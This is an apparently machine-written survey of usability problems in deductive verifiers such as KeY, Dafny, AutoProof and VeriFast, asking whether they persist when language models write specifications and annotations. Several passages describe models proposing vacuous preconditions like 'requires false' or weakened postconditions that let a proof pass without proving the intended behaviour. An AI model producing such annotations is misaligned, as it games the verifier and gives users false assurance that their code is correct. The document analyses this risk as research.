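# Usability problems in deductive verifiers for object-oriented programs, and whether they carry over to AI-assisted proof and specification tools

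## How a deductive verifier works, and how its usability is studied

Deductive verification checks software by mathematical proof. A programmer writes a specification, which states in a formal language what a piece of code should do. A tool called a deductive verifier then turns the code and specification into logical formulas and tries to prove them. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test tries only a few. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, point to an operating-system kernel, a compiler and an authorization engine at Amazon Web Services as evidence that the method can work on large projects, though its industrial use remains limited.

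People do much of the work in deductive verification. They write the specification, find out why a proof failed, and supply the steps that the tool cannot find alone. Grebing (2019), in *User Interaction in Deductive Interactive Program Verification*, counts this interaction among the main bottlenecks of real-world verification, even after years of progress in automatic provers. Object-oriented programs, which bundle data with the methods that change it, add some difficulties. Language models can now do a good part of the writing, so researchers need to check whether their findings about people and verifiers still hold when models share the work.

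### A purse, a contract and a proof

Burdy, Cheon and colleagues (2004), in *An overview of JML tools and applications*, explain the Java Modeling Language (JML) through a class that models an electronic purse. JML is a notation for specifications that programmers write inside Java comments, where the compiler ignores them and a verifier can read them. Marché, in *Simple Electronic Purse, Java version*, wrote a similar class for a verifier named Krakatoa. A smaller purse is enough to show the mechanism:

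```java
class Purse {
    int balance;
    //@ invariant balance >= 0;

    /*@ normal_behavior
      @ requires 0 <= amount && amount <= balance;
      @ assignable balance;
      @ ensures balance == \old(balance) - amount;
      @*/
    void withdraw(int amount) {
        balance = balance - amount;
    }
}
```

The `invariant` line is a class invariant, a property every purse must have whenever other code may use it. A method may break the invariant temporarily but must restore it before returning. The `requires` line is the precondition, which callers must guarantee, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition, which `withdraw` guarantees in return. Together, the precondition and postcondition make up the method's contract. `\old(balance)` stands for the balance before the call, `assignable` lists what the method may change, and `normal_behavior` rules out exceptions.

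To derive the proof obligation by hand, write *b* for the balance on entry and *a* for the amount. The verifier may assume the invariant, *b* ≥ 0, and the precondition, 0 ≤ *a* and *a* ≤ *b*. The body makes one assignment, after which the balance is *b* − *a*. This new balance has to satisfy the postcondition and the invariant, which gives a single formula:

```
(b ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ a  ∧  a ≤ b)   →   (b − a = b − a  ∧  b − a ≥ 0)
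```

The first half of the conclusion is trivially true, and the second follows from *a* ≤ *b*. The verifier also checks that the body writes only to `balance`, as the `assignable` line requires, and that it terminates, which it does because it has no loop. Java's integers wrap around on overflow, but *b* − *a* lies between 0 and *b*, so it always fits.

Grebing describes how KeY, a verifier for Java, reaches the same formula in visible steps. KeY starts from a formula that still contains the Java code: if the precondition holds, the code terminates and the postcondition holds afterwards. It then executes the code symbolically, with names in place of numbers. The assignment becomes an "update", `balance := balance − amount`, and once no code is left, KeY applies the update to the postcondition. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, generates its formula out of the user's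 view and passes it to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data.

Deleting `amount <= balance` from the precondition removes the obligation's third assumption. The obligation is then false for *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, a counterexample in which one is withdrawn from an empty purse. The programmer can restore the precondition and leave the check to callers, or have the method itself reject the withdrawal. Marché's `withdraw` takes the second approach. It accepts any non-negative amount and throws an exception if the purse holds too little. Both designs keep the balance from going negative. Which one is right depends on who will call the method, and that information is not available to a prover.

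An SMT solver can also return "unknown" or run out of time. Solvers handle the purse formula well because it only adds, subtracts and compares. A method that paid interest by multiplying the balance by a variable rate would be harder. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that products of variables take a formula outside the theories a solver can decide, so success depends on heuristics. Developers usually fix this by adding a helper annotation, such as an assertion that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative.

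A failed proof can therefore have several causes. Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt (2026), in *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification*, list a wrong implementation, a specification that is wrong or too weak, and automation that cannot prove a true statement. Each needs a different repair, so the user has to diagnose the cause first. A successful proof also needs interpreting, because wrong programs can satisfy a weak specification. Without its `ensures` line, for example, the contract would accept a `withdraw` that emptied the purse every time, since a balance of 0 satisfies the invariant.

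### Loops, shared objects and subclasses

`withdraw` is easy partly because it contains no loop. A verifier cannot go through a loop pass by pass when the number of passes is unknown, so it relies on a loop invariant, a property that holds before and after every pass. Grebing's example is a method that finds the largest number in an array. Its invariant includes the condition that the largest value found so far is at least as big as every entry already visited. The verifier proves that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, every entry has been visited, so the invariant implies the postcondition. To prove that the loop ends, the user adds a quantity that shrinks with each pass and never drops below zero, here the number of entries left.

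Method calls work in a similar way. When other code calls `withdraw`, the verifier ignores the body, proves the precondition at the point of the call and then assumes the postcondition. This keeps proofs small, but the caller's proof cannot use anything the contract leaves out. The contract therefore needs a frame condition, the `assignable` line, which lists what the method may change. In the longer class in Burdy, for example, the purse also stores a four-digit PIN. A caller who withdraws money and then checks the PIN needs to know that the withdrawal did not change it, and the postcondition covers only the balance. If the frame condition is omitted, JML's default is that the method may change everything. Burdy and colleagues note that contract languages like Eiffel traditionally lacked frame conditions, although verification depends on them.

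Aliasing means that two names refer to the same object. Suppose a method `transfer(from, to, amount)` withdraws from one purse, deposits into the other, and has the postcondition that the balance of `from` fell by `amount`. If a caller passes the same purse twice, the deposit cancels the withdrawal and the postcondition is false. Java permits that call, so the verifier has to account for it, and the author has to add `from != to` to the precondition. One such condition is enough for two purses, but a linked list needs a statement about where all its references may point.

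Inheritance lets a programmer define a subclass of `Purse`, say `LimitedPurse`, that overrides `withdraw` to accept at most 50 at a time. Code written for a `Purse` may receive a `LimitedPurse` at run time and try to withdraw 80, which the original contract allows. To keep existing proofs valid, an overriding method must accept at least the inputs that the original contract allows and guarantee at least what that contract guarantees. `LimitedPurse` violates this rule, which is known as behavioural subtyping.

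*Formal Specifications Investigated* (Lathouwers and Huisman, 2022) separates annotations that state properties the user wants from auxiliary annotations that guide the prover. A loop invariant is normally auxiliary, but Grebing calls it essential because no proof exists without it, however much computing time the solver gets. Other auxiliary annotations only speed up the search. The postcondition of `withdraw` can play either role, since the programmer who writes `Purse` wants to prove it, while the programmer who writes `transfer` uses it to prove something else.

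### Verifiers that show the proof and verifiers that hide it

KeY is an interactive verifier, in which the user can inspect and direct the proof. Its window shows the tree of proof steps, the Java code and the current goal. A goal consists of a list of assumptions and a list of formulas, at least one of which must follow from the assumptions. The user can select part of a formula and choose from the rules that apply to it, or start an automatic strategy and step in where it gets stuck. Researchers have used KeY to verify substantial parts of Java's library, including the sorting algorithm TimSort. However, showing the whole proof gives the user a great deal to look at. Pfeifer and colleagues describe goals that arise after thousands or tens of thousands of rule applications and no longer look much like the program.

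Dafny and AutoProof (a verifier for the object-oriented language Eiffel) are auto-active, meaning that the user works only in the source code, adding contracts and helper annotations, and the tool runs its prover without interaction. If the proof fails, the tool marks the place in the code, and the user edits the annotations and runs it again. This suits programmers who have never seen a logical calculus. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes graduate students who specified, implemented and verified sorting algorithms with AutoProof in a course. It also covers trials on object-oriented code not written with verification in mind.

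The division is not strict. Pfeifer and colleagues built an extension for KeY that displays an open goal as assumptions and assertions inside the Java source, so a user can often work with the code and turn to the calculus only when necessary. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are related tools in which people write the proof as text and the tool checks it.

### A language model in the loop

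In an AI-assisted tool, a language model typically takes the role of the auto-active user. It receives the code, perhaps with an English description, and proposes annotations for the verifier to check. If the verifier rejects something, the tool returns the error messages to the model, which revises its annotations. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the tool reaches a preset limit.

In the `withdraw` example, a model told that a customer must never overdraw might first propose only `requires 0 <= amount`. The verifier would report that it cannot prove the invariant, and the model could sensibly add `amount <= balance`. It could also add `requires false`, which makes the left side of the implication always false. The obligation then holds whatever the body does, so the proof succeeds even though no call can satisfy the precondition.

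How much harm a model's mistakes can do depends on which annotations it may write. If a person has fixed the contract and the model writes only loop invariants and assertions, its mistakes waste time but do little other harm, because the verifier has to prove those annotations too. The exception is an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof, so the tool has to forbid or report it. Laurel, which Mugnier and colleagues mention, performs this narrower task by generating assertions for Dafny. If the model also writes the contract, somebody has to read it and check that it says what was intended.

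### What usability means, and how to measure it

ISO 9241-11, the standard Grebing adopts, defines usability as the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which particular users pursue particular goals in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goals. Efficiency relates that result to the time and effort they spend, and satisfaction covers comfort and attitude. For `withdraw`, a tool is effective if the programmer ends up with a proof of the property the purse needs. The measures can give different results. For example, a programmer who accepts the contract with `requires false` finishes quickly and may feel content, but has proved nothing about withdrawals. Competitions between verifiers mostly don't measure usability, since they compare which problems the tools can handle.

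Researchers studying usability can use questionnaires, focus groups or interviews, all of which collect what users remember and think. Questionnaires are inexpensive, and standard ones let researchers compare products. But SUMI, a widely used one, calls for 12 to 20 respondents, which is a lot for a tool with few users, and researchers cannot follow up on unclear answers as they can in an interview. In a focus group, a moderator leads about five to ten users through a discussion of an hour or two. Grebing used this method with users of KeY and Isabelle.

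To observe how people use a verifier, a researcher sets them a task, records the screen and asks them to think aloud. This captures detours and wrong guesses that they might later forget. A controlled experiment gives comparable people the same tasks under different conditions, for example with and without an AI assistant, and compares correctness and time. It is the best way to show that the tool caused a difference, but it needs more participants and usually small, artificial tasks.

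### Two interview studies

The broadest recent evidence on professional practice comes from two interview studies, both published in October 2025. Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users for about an hour each between September 2024 and March 2025. They recruited participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals from earlier participants. Each participant had to have worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines. Most had at least four years of experience, and their projects included cryptography, authorization, storage and distributed systems. The researchers analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, which derives categories from the data. They paraphrased 1,081 segments, condensed these into 325 codes and arrived at six categories, including brittle proofs and the learning curve. They stopped recruiting when the last few participants began to repeat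 the main ideas.

Brugger and colleagues studied a broader group. They approached 56 practitioners and interviewed 30, from 17 institutions, again for about an hour each. One turned out to lack experience with deductive verification, so their counts are out of 29. Each participant filled in a short questionnaire before the interview. Of the 30, 26 used automated deductive verifiers and 15 used interactive theorem provers; some used both. Together they named 27 tools. The interviewers asked participants to describe one success and one failure in detail, then asked about their workflow, the hardest parts and the barriers to wider use. The researchers used thematic analysis, labeling passages and grouping the labels into recurring themes.

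Both samples lean towards people who have kept using verification tools. Mugnier's group had no complete novices and only two women, and a single researcher did all the coding. In the other study, 27 of the 30 interviews dealt at least partly with industrial projects, but 21 participants worked in academia or the public sector and 17 helped to develop tools they used. People who tried a verifier for a month and gave up are largely missing from both. When experienced users and tool builders still struggle with something, that is strong evidence of a real difficulty, but beginners may also struggle with things these participants did not mention. The counts may also understate how common a problem is. When 12 of 29 people bring up a problem in an open conversation, the other 17 may have it too, and nobody has measured how many hours it takes.

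Neither study reports how much of its material concerns object-oriented code. Dafny has classes and mutable objects, and Mugnier's participants discussed frame conditions and aliasing, though several preferred to write specifications in a functional style that avoids both. Brugger's sample mixes verifiers for ordinary programming languages with proof assistants. The two studies are therefore most useful as evidence about problems that hardly depend on programming style, such as unclear failures or proofs that break after an update. Work with KeY and AutoProof is more relevant to class invariants and inheritance.

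They also describe a time when people did most of the proving. Brugger's script had no question about AI, and the eight participants who raised it said they hoped it would generate specifications and proofs.

### Where a difficulty goes when an AI helps

With AI assistance, a difficulty found in the older studies may stay with the person, move to the AI tool, or disappear. Finding a loop invariant may move to the tool. If the model repeatedly fails to find one for the same reason that people did, the difficulty remains, but it leads to failed runs and uses computing time instead of the programmer's time. Deciding whether customers should be able to overdraw their accounts is likely to stay with the person, because the answer depends on what someone intends, not on the code. The difficulty of remembering the exact spelling of a JML keyword might disappear.

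A finding counts as carrying over only if its cause is still present and someone has observed its effect, on the person or the tool, while an AI did part of the work. Evidence of effects on people comes from how they perform with assistance, and evidence of effects on tools comes from records of where their attempts fail. A difficulty can also carry over only in part. For example, a model may write the contract for `withdraw` in seconds, but the user still has to notice that `amount <= balance` is missing.

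## Writing contracts and annotations for object-oriented code

The contract for `withdraw` is short because the method changes one field of one object. When a method involves a second object, the programmer also has to account for aliasing and maintain two class invariants. Studies of AutoProof show that this adds a lot of work, both for students and for the tool's developers. Language models can now write most of the annotations for small methods, but the evidence on shared objects is less encouraging.

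### A transfer between two purses

Written as a method of `Purse`, the transfer mentioned earlier looks like this:

```java
void transfer(Purse other, int amount) {
    balance = balance - amount;
    other.balance = other.balance + amount;
}
```

A programmer specifying `transfer` might reuse the contract of `withdraw`, including its postcondition `balance == \old(balance) - amount`. If the sender holds 10 and the amount is 3, the sender should end with 7. The verifier rejects this contract because the sender and receiver can be the same object, as in `p.transfer(p, 3)`. In that call, the first assignment lowers the balance to 7 and the second raises it back to 10.

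To find the missing precondition, write *b* for the sender's balance on entry and *a* for the amount. The sender's final balance depends on whether the two names refer to the same object:

```
other ≠ this:    b − a
other = this:    (b − a) + a  =  b
```

The postcondition requires *b* − *a*. In the second case this becomes *b* = *b* − *a*, which is true only when *a* is 0. The proof therefore needs the precondition `other != this`, or the slightly weaker `other != this || amount == 0`. The author could also allow self-transfers and write a separate postcondition for them, which makes the contract longer but restricts callers less.

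The recipient's balance needs a limit too. If it is *c* on entry, the method writes *c* + *a*, which may exceed the largest Java integer and wrap around to a negative number. That would break the recipient's class invariant. The frame condition also has to list both balances, or the verifier rejects the second assignment. The full contract is longer than the method:

```java
/*@ normal_behavior
  @ requires other != this;
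  @ requires 0 <= amount && amount <= balance;
  @ requires other.balance <= Integer.MAX_VALUE - amount;
  @ assignable balance, other.balance;
  @ ensures balance == \old(balance) - amount;
  @ ensures other.balance == \old(other.balance) + amount;
  @*/
```

Callers have to do some of the work. Suppose a caller also has a purse named `savings` containing 50, and calls `p.transfer(q, 3)`. To conclude from the frame condition that `savings` still contains 50, the caller must prove that `savings` is neither `p` nor `q`. Among *n* purses there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to tell apart, so ten purses make 45 pairs. Programmers can avoid writing 45 inequalities by storing the purses in a collection and stating once that its entries are distinct, but every method that changes the collection then has to preserve that property.

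### Invariants that depend on other objects

The invariant of `Purse` concerns only the purse's own field. Suppose a class `Bank` keeps a list of purses and a field `total`, with the invariant that `total` equals the sum of their balances. A transfer between two of the bank's purses breaks this invariant between the two assignments and then restores it, but a direct call to `withdraw` breaks it permanently. A verifier checking `withdraw` would not report this, because nothing in `Purse` mentions a bank.

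Verifiers therefore need a rule about when code may rely on an invariant. One such rule is ownership, under which the bank owns its purses and other code may change them only through the bank. In AutoProof, an object is "wrapped", roughly, when it is in a consistent state and no other object owns it. Some objects depend on each other, but neither owns the other. *The AutoProof Verifier* gives the example of a transport library in which each stop lists its lines and each line lists its stops. AutoProof handles such objects with a method called semantic collaboration, which needs further annotations about how the objects depend on one another.

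Inheritance complicates frame conditions. Suppose a subclass `LoggedPurse` records every withdrawal in a log. The contract in `Purse` lets `withdraw` change only `balance`, so the overriding method cannot write to the log. The author can widen the frame condition in `Purse`, but then callers can conclude less about what `withdraw` leaves unchanged for every purse. Alternatively, `Purse` can declare an abstract name for all of a purse's state, and each subclass can define what that name covers. This works best if the author of `Purse` expected subclasses when writing it.

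### What students managed with AutoProof

*The AutoProof Verifier* describes a graduate course in which nine groups of up to three students wrote a list class and a sorting routine that combined quick sort with bucket sort. The instructors supplied a skeleton class that already contained the ownership annotations, so that students could concentrate on the algorithms. All nine groups implemented both sorts. Eight groups fully specified quick sort and six proved it, while six fully specified bucket sort and five proved it. For each sort, two more groups proved that the output was sorted but not that it contained the same elements as the input.

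The missing proof shows that a helper annotation can have little to do with the program itself. The contract compared input and output as bags, collections that ignore order but count repeats. AutoProof could not prove that adding the next element to the bag of the first *i* − 1 elements gives the bag of the first *i*. One group solved this with an extra assertion about sequences, found essentially by trial and error. Others added every check they could think of, filling their code with annotations. Three of the groups credited with a full proof relied on an "obvious" lemma of this kind that they couldn't prove.

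Three groups wrote contradictory specifications, typically because they used ownership annotations they didn't understand. One group required the array to be wrapped, and therefore unowned, but the class invariant made the list the array's owner. No call could satisfy both conditions, so the proof succeeded vacuously, as it would with `requires false`.

Khazeev, Mazzara and colleagues at Innopolis University in Russia later measured how long such work takes in *Towards A Broader Acceptance Of Formal Verification Tools* (2019). They asked 22 master's students to specify and verify two exercises each from AutoProof's online tutorial. All the students had at least three years of industrial experience but had used formal methods only in courses. They attended a lecture on AutoProof, worked at home without a time limit, and logged their difficulties. The students had little reason to cheat because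 the exercise was ungraded and the solutions were public.

In one exercise, students had to verify a clock class with hours, minutes and seconds, whose 56 lines of code needed 35 annotations. Eleven of the 17 students who tried it succeeded, taking between 19 minutes and more than ten hours, with an average of 180 minutes. Those who failed spent 150 minutes on average. Ten of 19 students verified a linear search, two of five a binary search, and one of three a sorting algorithm. Across all exercises, 24 of 44 attempts succeeded.

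Loop invariants blocked students most often, in nine cases. Postconditions, frame conditions and model queries (the abstract descriptions of an object's state that AutoProof uses in contracts) blocked them in seven cases each. The clock task produced a typical weak postcondition. Increasing the seconds can also change the minutes and hours, so a frame condition has to permit those changes and the postcondition has to specify when they happen, but students often forgot the hours. By contrast, everyone who tried the task managed to write the class invariant, which only limits each field to a valid range.

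That last result applies only to invariants about a single object. The tutorial also contained exercises on ownership and consistency between objects, but no student chose one. The times are self-reported, and a student with more practice would be faster. Even so, three hours for a clock is a long time for someone deciding whether to adopt the tool.

### Ordinary programs and first-time users

AutoProof's developers also tried the tool on four programs from an introductory programming course, which instructors had written without verification in mind. Three were board games of increasing complexity and the fourth was the transport library. The developers changed the code as little as possible and added the annotations the proofs required. The original programs had preconditions, postconditions and class invariants, but no annotations of the kinds in the middle columns below. The ratio compares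 annotations with code, in tokens.

| Program | Lines of code | Loop annotations | Frame conditions | Assertions | Ownership and similar | Annotation-to-code ratio, before → after | Routines verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game 1 | 165 | 37 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.2 → 1.2 | 100% |
| Board game 2 | 307 | 57 | 8 | 7 | 29 | 0.3 → 1.4 | 100% |
| Board game 3 | 608 | 86 | 49 | 37 | 95 | 0.2 → 1.1 | 93% |
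| Transport library | 1,220 | 30 | 46 | 114 | 275 | 0.5 → 1.3 | 78% |

In the smallest game, loop annotations make up almost half of the added lines. In the transport library they make up about 5%, while annotations for AutoProof's own methodology, mainly ownership and collaboration, make up 43%. As more objects in a program depend on one another, the effort shifts from loops to object structure. An evaluation based on small algorithms will therefore miss much of what makes object-oriented specifications long.

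Class invariants caused trouble even in the simpler games. AutoProof normally gives the prover the whole invariant of every visible object, and these large formulas cluttered the proofs. The developers switched to a mode that hides invariants by default and used assertions to bring in one clause at a time. This worked, but it required more annotations.

The third game, a simplified Monopoly, had the inheritance problem described above. Its board consists of squares, and a subclass represents property that players can buy. When someone lands on a property, its owner receives rent. The frame condition of the general square class could not describe this payment because ordinary squares have no owner, and the subclass could not add it without contradicting the parent's frame condition. Players and properties also referred to each other. The developers left these routines unverified and concluded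 that specifying complicated frames is "simply not possible as an afterthought".

These were experts working with library classes they had already verified, so a newcomer would probably need more time and annotations. *Initial steps towards assessing the usability of a verification tool* (Khazeev, Rivera and colleagues, 2017) describes a first-time user verifying a class for mathematical sets. The user first built it on a linked list from the verified library, found this too complicated, and switched to a simpler list. AutoProof then reported that `default_is_closed` might be violated for a private field. The fix was to add `owns = [data]` to the class invariant, which is hard to guess without knowing the ownership method. The order of the invariant's clauses also mattered, because the proof failed when the ownership clause came second.

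The set class also required redundant annotations. An empty frame condition expressed that its `union` function changes no existing object, but the user also had to mark the function as "impure" before AutoProof would allow the wrapping operations the function needed.

A larger trial used Tokeneer, a security system that the US National Security Agency had commissioned as a test of rigorous development. In *Usability of AutoProof*, Khazeev, Rivera and colleagues (2016) implemented and specified Tokeneer's enrolment procedure in Eiffel. AutoProof completed 22 of 38 proofs automatically. Eight failed because the assertions were too weak, and the rest hit internal errors, mostly because the contracts included object creation. One class invariant required the displayed message to come from a fixed list. The method that sets the message therefore needed a matching precondition as well as a frame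 condition, although its body was a single assignment.

### What practitioners find hard about specifications

Professional users also find specifications hard to write. In interviews by Brugger and colleagues, four of 29 participants found the volume of specifications overwhelming, and seven found it difficult to express requirements formally. Five struggled to decide how strong a specification should be. It has to be strong enough to be worth proving, but each extra guarantee makes the proof harder. One participant reported that engineers felt annotations were "polluting" their code. The researchers list the effort of writing specifications and annotations among the five main barriers to wider use.

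Six participants also raised the difficulty of finding the right level of abstraction. One explained that you have to guess early what later proofs will need. For example, a contract for `transfer` could specify the exact new balance of each purse, or guarantee only that the sum stays the same. The second version is shorter and still holds after changes such as adding a transfer fee paid into a third purse, if the sum includes that purse. But a caller who needs the sender's exact balance can't use it.

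Mugnier and colleagues found that experienced Dafny users avoid part of this work by specifying methods with pure functions, which compute a result without changing anything. Five of their 14 participants reported doing this. For `transfer`, the function would take two balances and an amount and return the pair (*b* − *a*, *c* + *a*). Numbers cannot alias, so proofs about the function need no frame conditions. The developer still has to prove that the method implements the function, and that proof requires `other != this`. Much of the remaining reasoning can then use the function.

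One participant wrote specifications in several layers. The lowest described the implementation using mathematical sequences and maps in place of vectors and hash tables. Another hid the algorithm behind an interface so the team could verify components independently. The participant warned that a specification closely resembling the code is as likely to contain a bug as the code. A second participant said that inserting into a linked list takes a few lines of code, but stating where all the pointers may point takes a great deal of work.

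Participants drew on documentation, tests and existing code to write specifications, and each source had gaps. One called it "extremely time-consuming" to work out abstract properties from Java code. This is an obvious task to hand to a language model, which can process the code in seconds, but a specification derived from the code describes what the code does, which may differ from what the programmer intended.

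### Helper annotations written by a model

Mistakes in loop invariants and assertions do little harm when a person has fixed the contract. The same holds for the contracts of called methods, as Teuber and Beckert explain in *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification* (2025). In this variant of their example, one method calls another:

```java
//@ ensures \result == 4*n;
int quadruple(int n) { return twice(n + n); }
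int twice(int k) { return k + k; }
```

A person has specified `quadruple`, and the model has to supply a contract for `twice` that lets the verifier prove it. The postcondition `\result == 2*k` works. A postcondition saying only that the result is even would be true of `twice` but too weak to prove `quadruple`. The verifier would also accept `twice` with the precondition `requires false`, but the proof of `quadruple` would fail because `false` would have to be proved before the call to `twice`. If nothing else in the program calls a method, there is no caller's proof to reveal a contract like this, so a person has to check it.

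Teuber and Beckert tested GPT-4o with KeY on Java programs that each lacked one annotation. The tasks included frame conditions and arrays. In up to 50 attempts per task, the model found 24 of 27 loop invariants but only 8 of 14 contracts for called methods. The gap may arise because a contract has to be both true of the method's body and strong enough for the caller, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Restarting from scratch worked about as well as giving the model KeY's error information. The test was easier than ordinary use, where several annotations are usually missing at once.

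Newer models do much better. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 110 Dafny programs that came with comments and tests. With at most eight rounds of repair, the models produced correct annotations for 98.2% of the programs. In a statistical analysis, assertions and other proof helpers contributed disproportionately to the difficulty. Students in the AutoProof course similarly could specify a sorted permutation more easily than they could guide the tool to a proof of it.

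In that experiment the models also wrote the preconditions and postconditions, and the researchers checked them with assertions in the test code. This gives some protection against contracts that are wrong or too weak, but only for behaviour that the tests cover.

### Contracts written by a model

Most work on the Java Modeling Language (JML) has given models the harder job of writing a program's specification from its code. In *SpecGen*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for a full set of JML annotations and gave it the error messages from the verifier OpenJML for up to ten rounds. If that failed, their tool changed operators in the model's answer, for instance `<=` to `<` or "for all" to "there exists", and searched for a version that passed verification. This helped because the model usually got the structure right but the exact relation between variables wrong.

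SpecGen produced verifiable annotations for 279 of 385 programs, compared with 98 for Houdini, a tool that fills in fixed templates. The programs averaged just over 20 lines, and most contained no loop. On a more varied set of 120 programs, SpecGen succeeded with 24 of the 26 without branches or loops, but only 13 of the 21 with nested loops.

Searching for annotations that pass can favour weaker ones. Suppose the model gives `withdraw` the postcondition `balance < \old(balance)`. The proof fails because the amount may be 0. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the proof, but the new postcondition would also accept a method that withdraws twice the requested amount. As *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out, successful verification shows that code and specification agree, but not how much of the method's behaviour the specification describes.

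*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) measured this difference. The tool sends a program to one model and calls a second if the first fails. It produced annotations that verified for 119 of the same 120 programs, compared with 100 for SpecGen. On average 69% of attempts succeeded, so users may need to run it more than once. To test how much the annotations specified, Ayon and Ahmed made small changes to the programs and checked how many altered versions the annotations ruled out. They ruled out about 60% on average, so many of the altered programs would also have passed verification.

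Such tools also tend to specify what the code actually does, which Ma and colleagues state as their aim. *Path2Spec* (2026) gives the model the input condition and output of each path through a program, and prompts it to turn the conditions into preconditions and the outputs into postconditions. OpenJML then checks the result, and its error messages guide any repairs. This is useful for documenting existing code. But if `withdraw` contained a bug that charged customers twice, a specification that accurately summarised its paths would include the double charge, and the proof would succeed.

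In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) found similar problems using C programs. They asked three models for annotations in a single attempt and checked them with the verifier Frama-C. On average, Frama-C proved about 94% of the proof obligations from DeepSeek-V3.2's annotations, 83% of those from OLMo 3.1's and 82% of those from GPT-5.2's. These rates don't show which model writes the best specifications, because the annotations themselves generate the obligations and a model can score well with trivially true conditions. The researchers found some such conditions. The number of prover runs also differed between models.

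### Ownership, frames and aliasing in generated annotations

Java benchmarks like SpecGen's group programs by branches and loops, so they reveal little about aliasing. Better evidence comes from VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic, which describes memory in separate pieces. A C version of `transfer` could have this contract:

```c
void transfer(struct purse *from, struct purse *to, int amount)
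/*@ requires purse(from, ?b) &*& purse(to, ?c)
        &*& 0 <= amount &*& amount <= b
        &*& c + amount <= INT_MAX; @*/
/*@ ensures purse(from, b - amount) &*& purse(to, c + amount); @*/
```

Here `purse(from, ?b)` means that the function owns that purse's memory, and it names the purse's balance *b*. The symbol `&*&` means "and, in separate memory". A caller with only one purse cannot supply two separate pieces of memory, so the contract rules out aliasing. It also works as a frame condition, because the function may touch only memory that it owns. However, the programmer must track ownership inside the body. For example, the programmer may need an `open` annotation to unpack the `purse` description into individual fields before reading a balance, and a `close` to pack it up again afterwards.

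Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested how well models write VeriFast specifications. They gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each in three versions that described the intended behaviour in English, in a formal contract, or in a fuller contract with details VeriFast needs. Each model had one attempt per version and received no error messages. Of the 2,727 results, 31.4% verified. The rate rose from 24.6% with English descriptions to 39.9% with the fullest contracts.

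Results varied more by type of function. Of the functions with only simple uses of memory, 51.2% verified, compared with 30.9% of those that needed recursive descriptions of data structures such as linked lists, and 11.4% of those with loops. In separation logic, a loop invariant has to state which memory the loop owns as well as what the loop has computed so far, so it combines two of the obstacles from the AutoProof studies.

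The models left the effect of the source code unchanged in 91% of results, and 92% of contracts were equivalent to the original or stronger. Of the 116 contracts that the models weakened, 114 came from English descriptions. When models started from a formal contract, they weakened it in only two of 1,818 cases. A team can reduce this risk by writing the contract formally and preventing the tool from changing it or the code, although some programs verify only if one of them is changed.

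To see why proofs failed, the researchers repaired 354 failed results by hand. They found 1,652 errors and sorted them by severity:

| Type of error | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 23% | VeriFast could not parse the annotation or its types did not match |
| Practical | 71% | The logic was sound, but VeriFast needed more help to complete the proof |
| Theoretical | 6% | The specification was logically wrong or too weak |

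More than half of all errors occurred because the annotations did not give VeriFast a piece of memory it needed at that point. Often the model had left out an `open`, a `close` or a lemma. These mistakes resemble that of the AutoProof user who did not know that the invariant needed `owns = [data]`. In both cases, the missing annotation concerned the verifier's method more than the program's purpose.

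Better automation could remove some of these errors. VeriFast's option to infer simple `open` and `close` steps fixed 39.4% of the errors involving them. Giving the models error messages and repeated attempts should help too, so the 31.4% success rate probably understates what a current tool can do. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and even the newest models named in the other experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old. The types of error will probably stay informative longer than the success rate.

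There is less evidence on frame conditions in Java. Ayon and Ahmed list a wrong `assignable` clause among the small mistakes that can make an otherwise sound specification fail, but they don't report how often this happens. There is even less evidence on class invariants and inheritance. The VeriFast study used C, which has no classes, and the KeY tasks required only loop invariants and contracts. The Monopoly property that AutoProof's developers failed to verify would be a useful test for current models, because a model would have to redesign the parent class's contract without breaking the proofs that already depend on it.

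## Finding out why a proof failed

To learn why so many model-written VeriFast specifications failed, Fan and colleagues had to repair 354 of them by hand. Anyone with a failed proof also has to find the cause, because a verifier reports which statement it could not prove but usually not why. The code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong or too weak, or the prover may be unable to prove a true statement.

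A user who misdiagnoses a failed proof will change the wrong thing. They will rewrite a working program if they blame the code when the prover is at fault, and they may weaken the contract until it permits the bug if they blame the specification for an error in the code.

### One message for three causes

One of the Dafny users interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues supplied an example, slightly shortened here. The method calculates a percentage of a number, and its author wants to prove that the result is never negative:

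```dafny
method applyDiscount(x: real, percent: real) returns (res: real)
  requires 0.0 <= x
  requires 0.0 <= percent <= 100.0
  ensures 0.0 <= res
{
  var factor := percent / 100.0;
  res := x * factor;
}
```

Dafny rejects the method, reporting that it could not prove the postcondition `0.0 <= res` on this return path. But the method is correct. `percent` cannot be negative, so neither can `factor`, and the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. The solver fails to prove this because `x * factor` multiplies two variables, so it has to rely on heuristics.

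Either of two small changes would make Dafny give the same message and point to the same postcondition, but for different reasons. If `requires 0.0 <= x` is removed, the specification is at fault, because an `x` of −10 and a `percent` of 50 give −5. If the precondition stays and the last line becomes `res := x * (factor - 1.0)`, the code is at fault, because an `x` of 10 and a `percent` of 50 also give −5.

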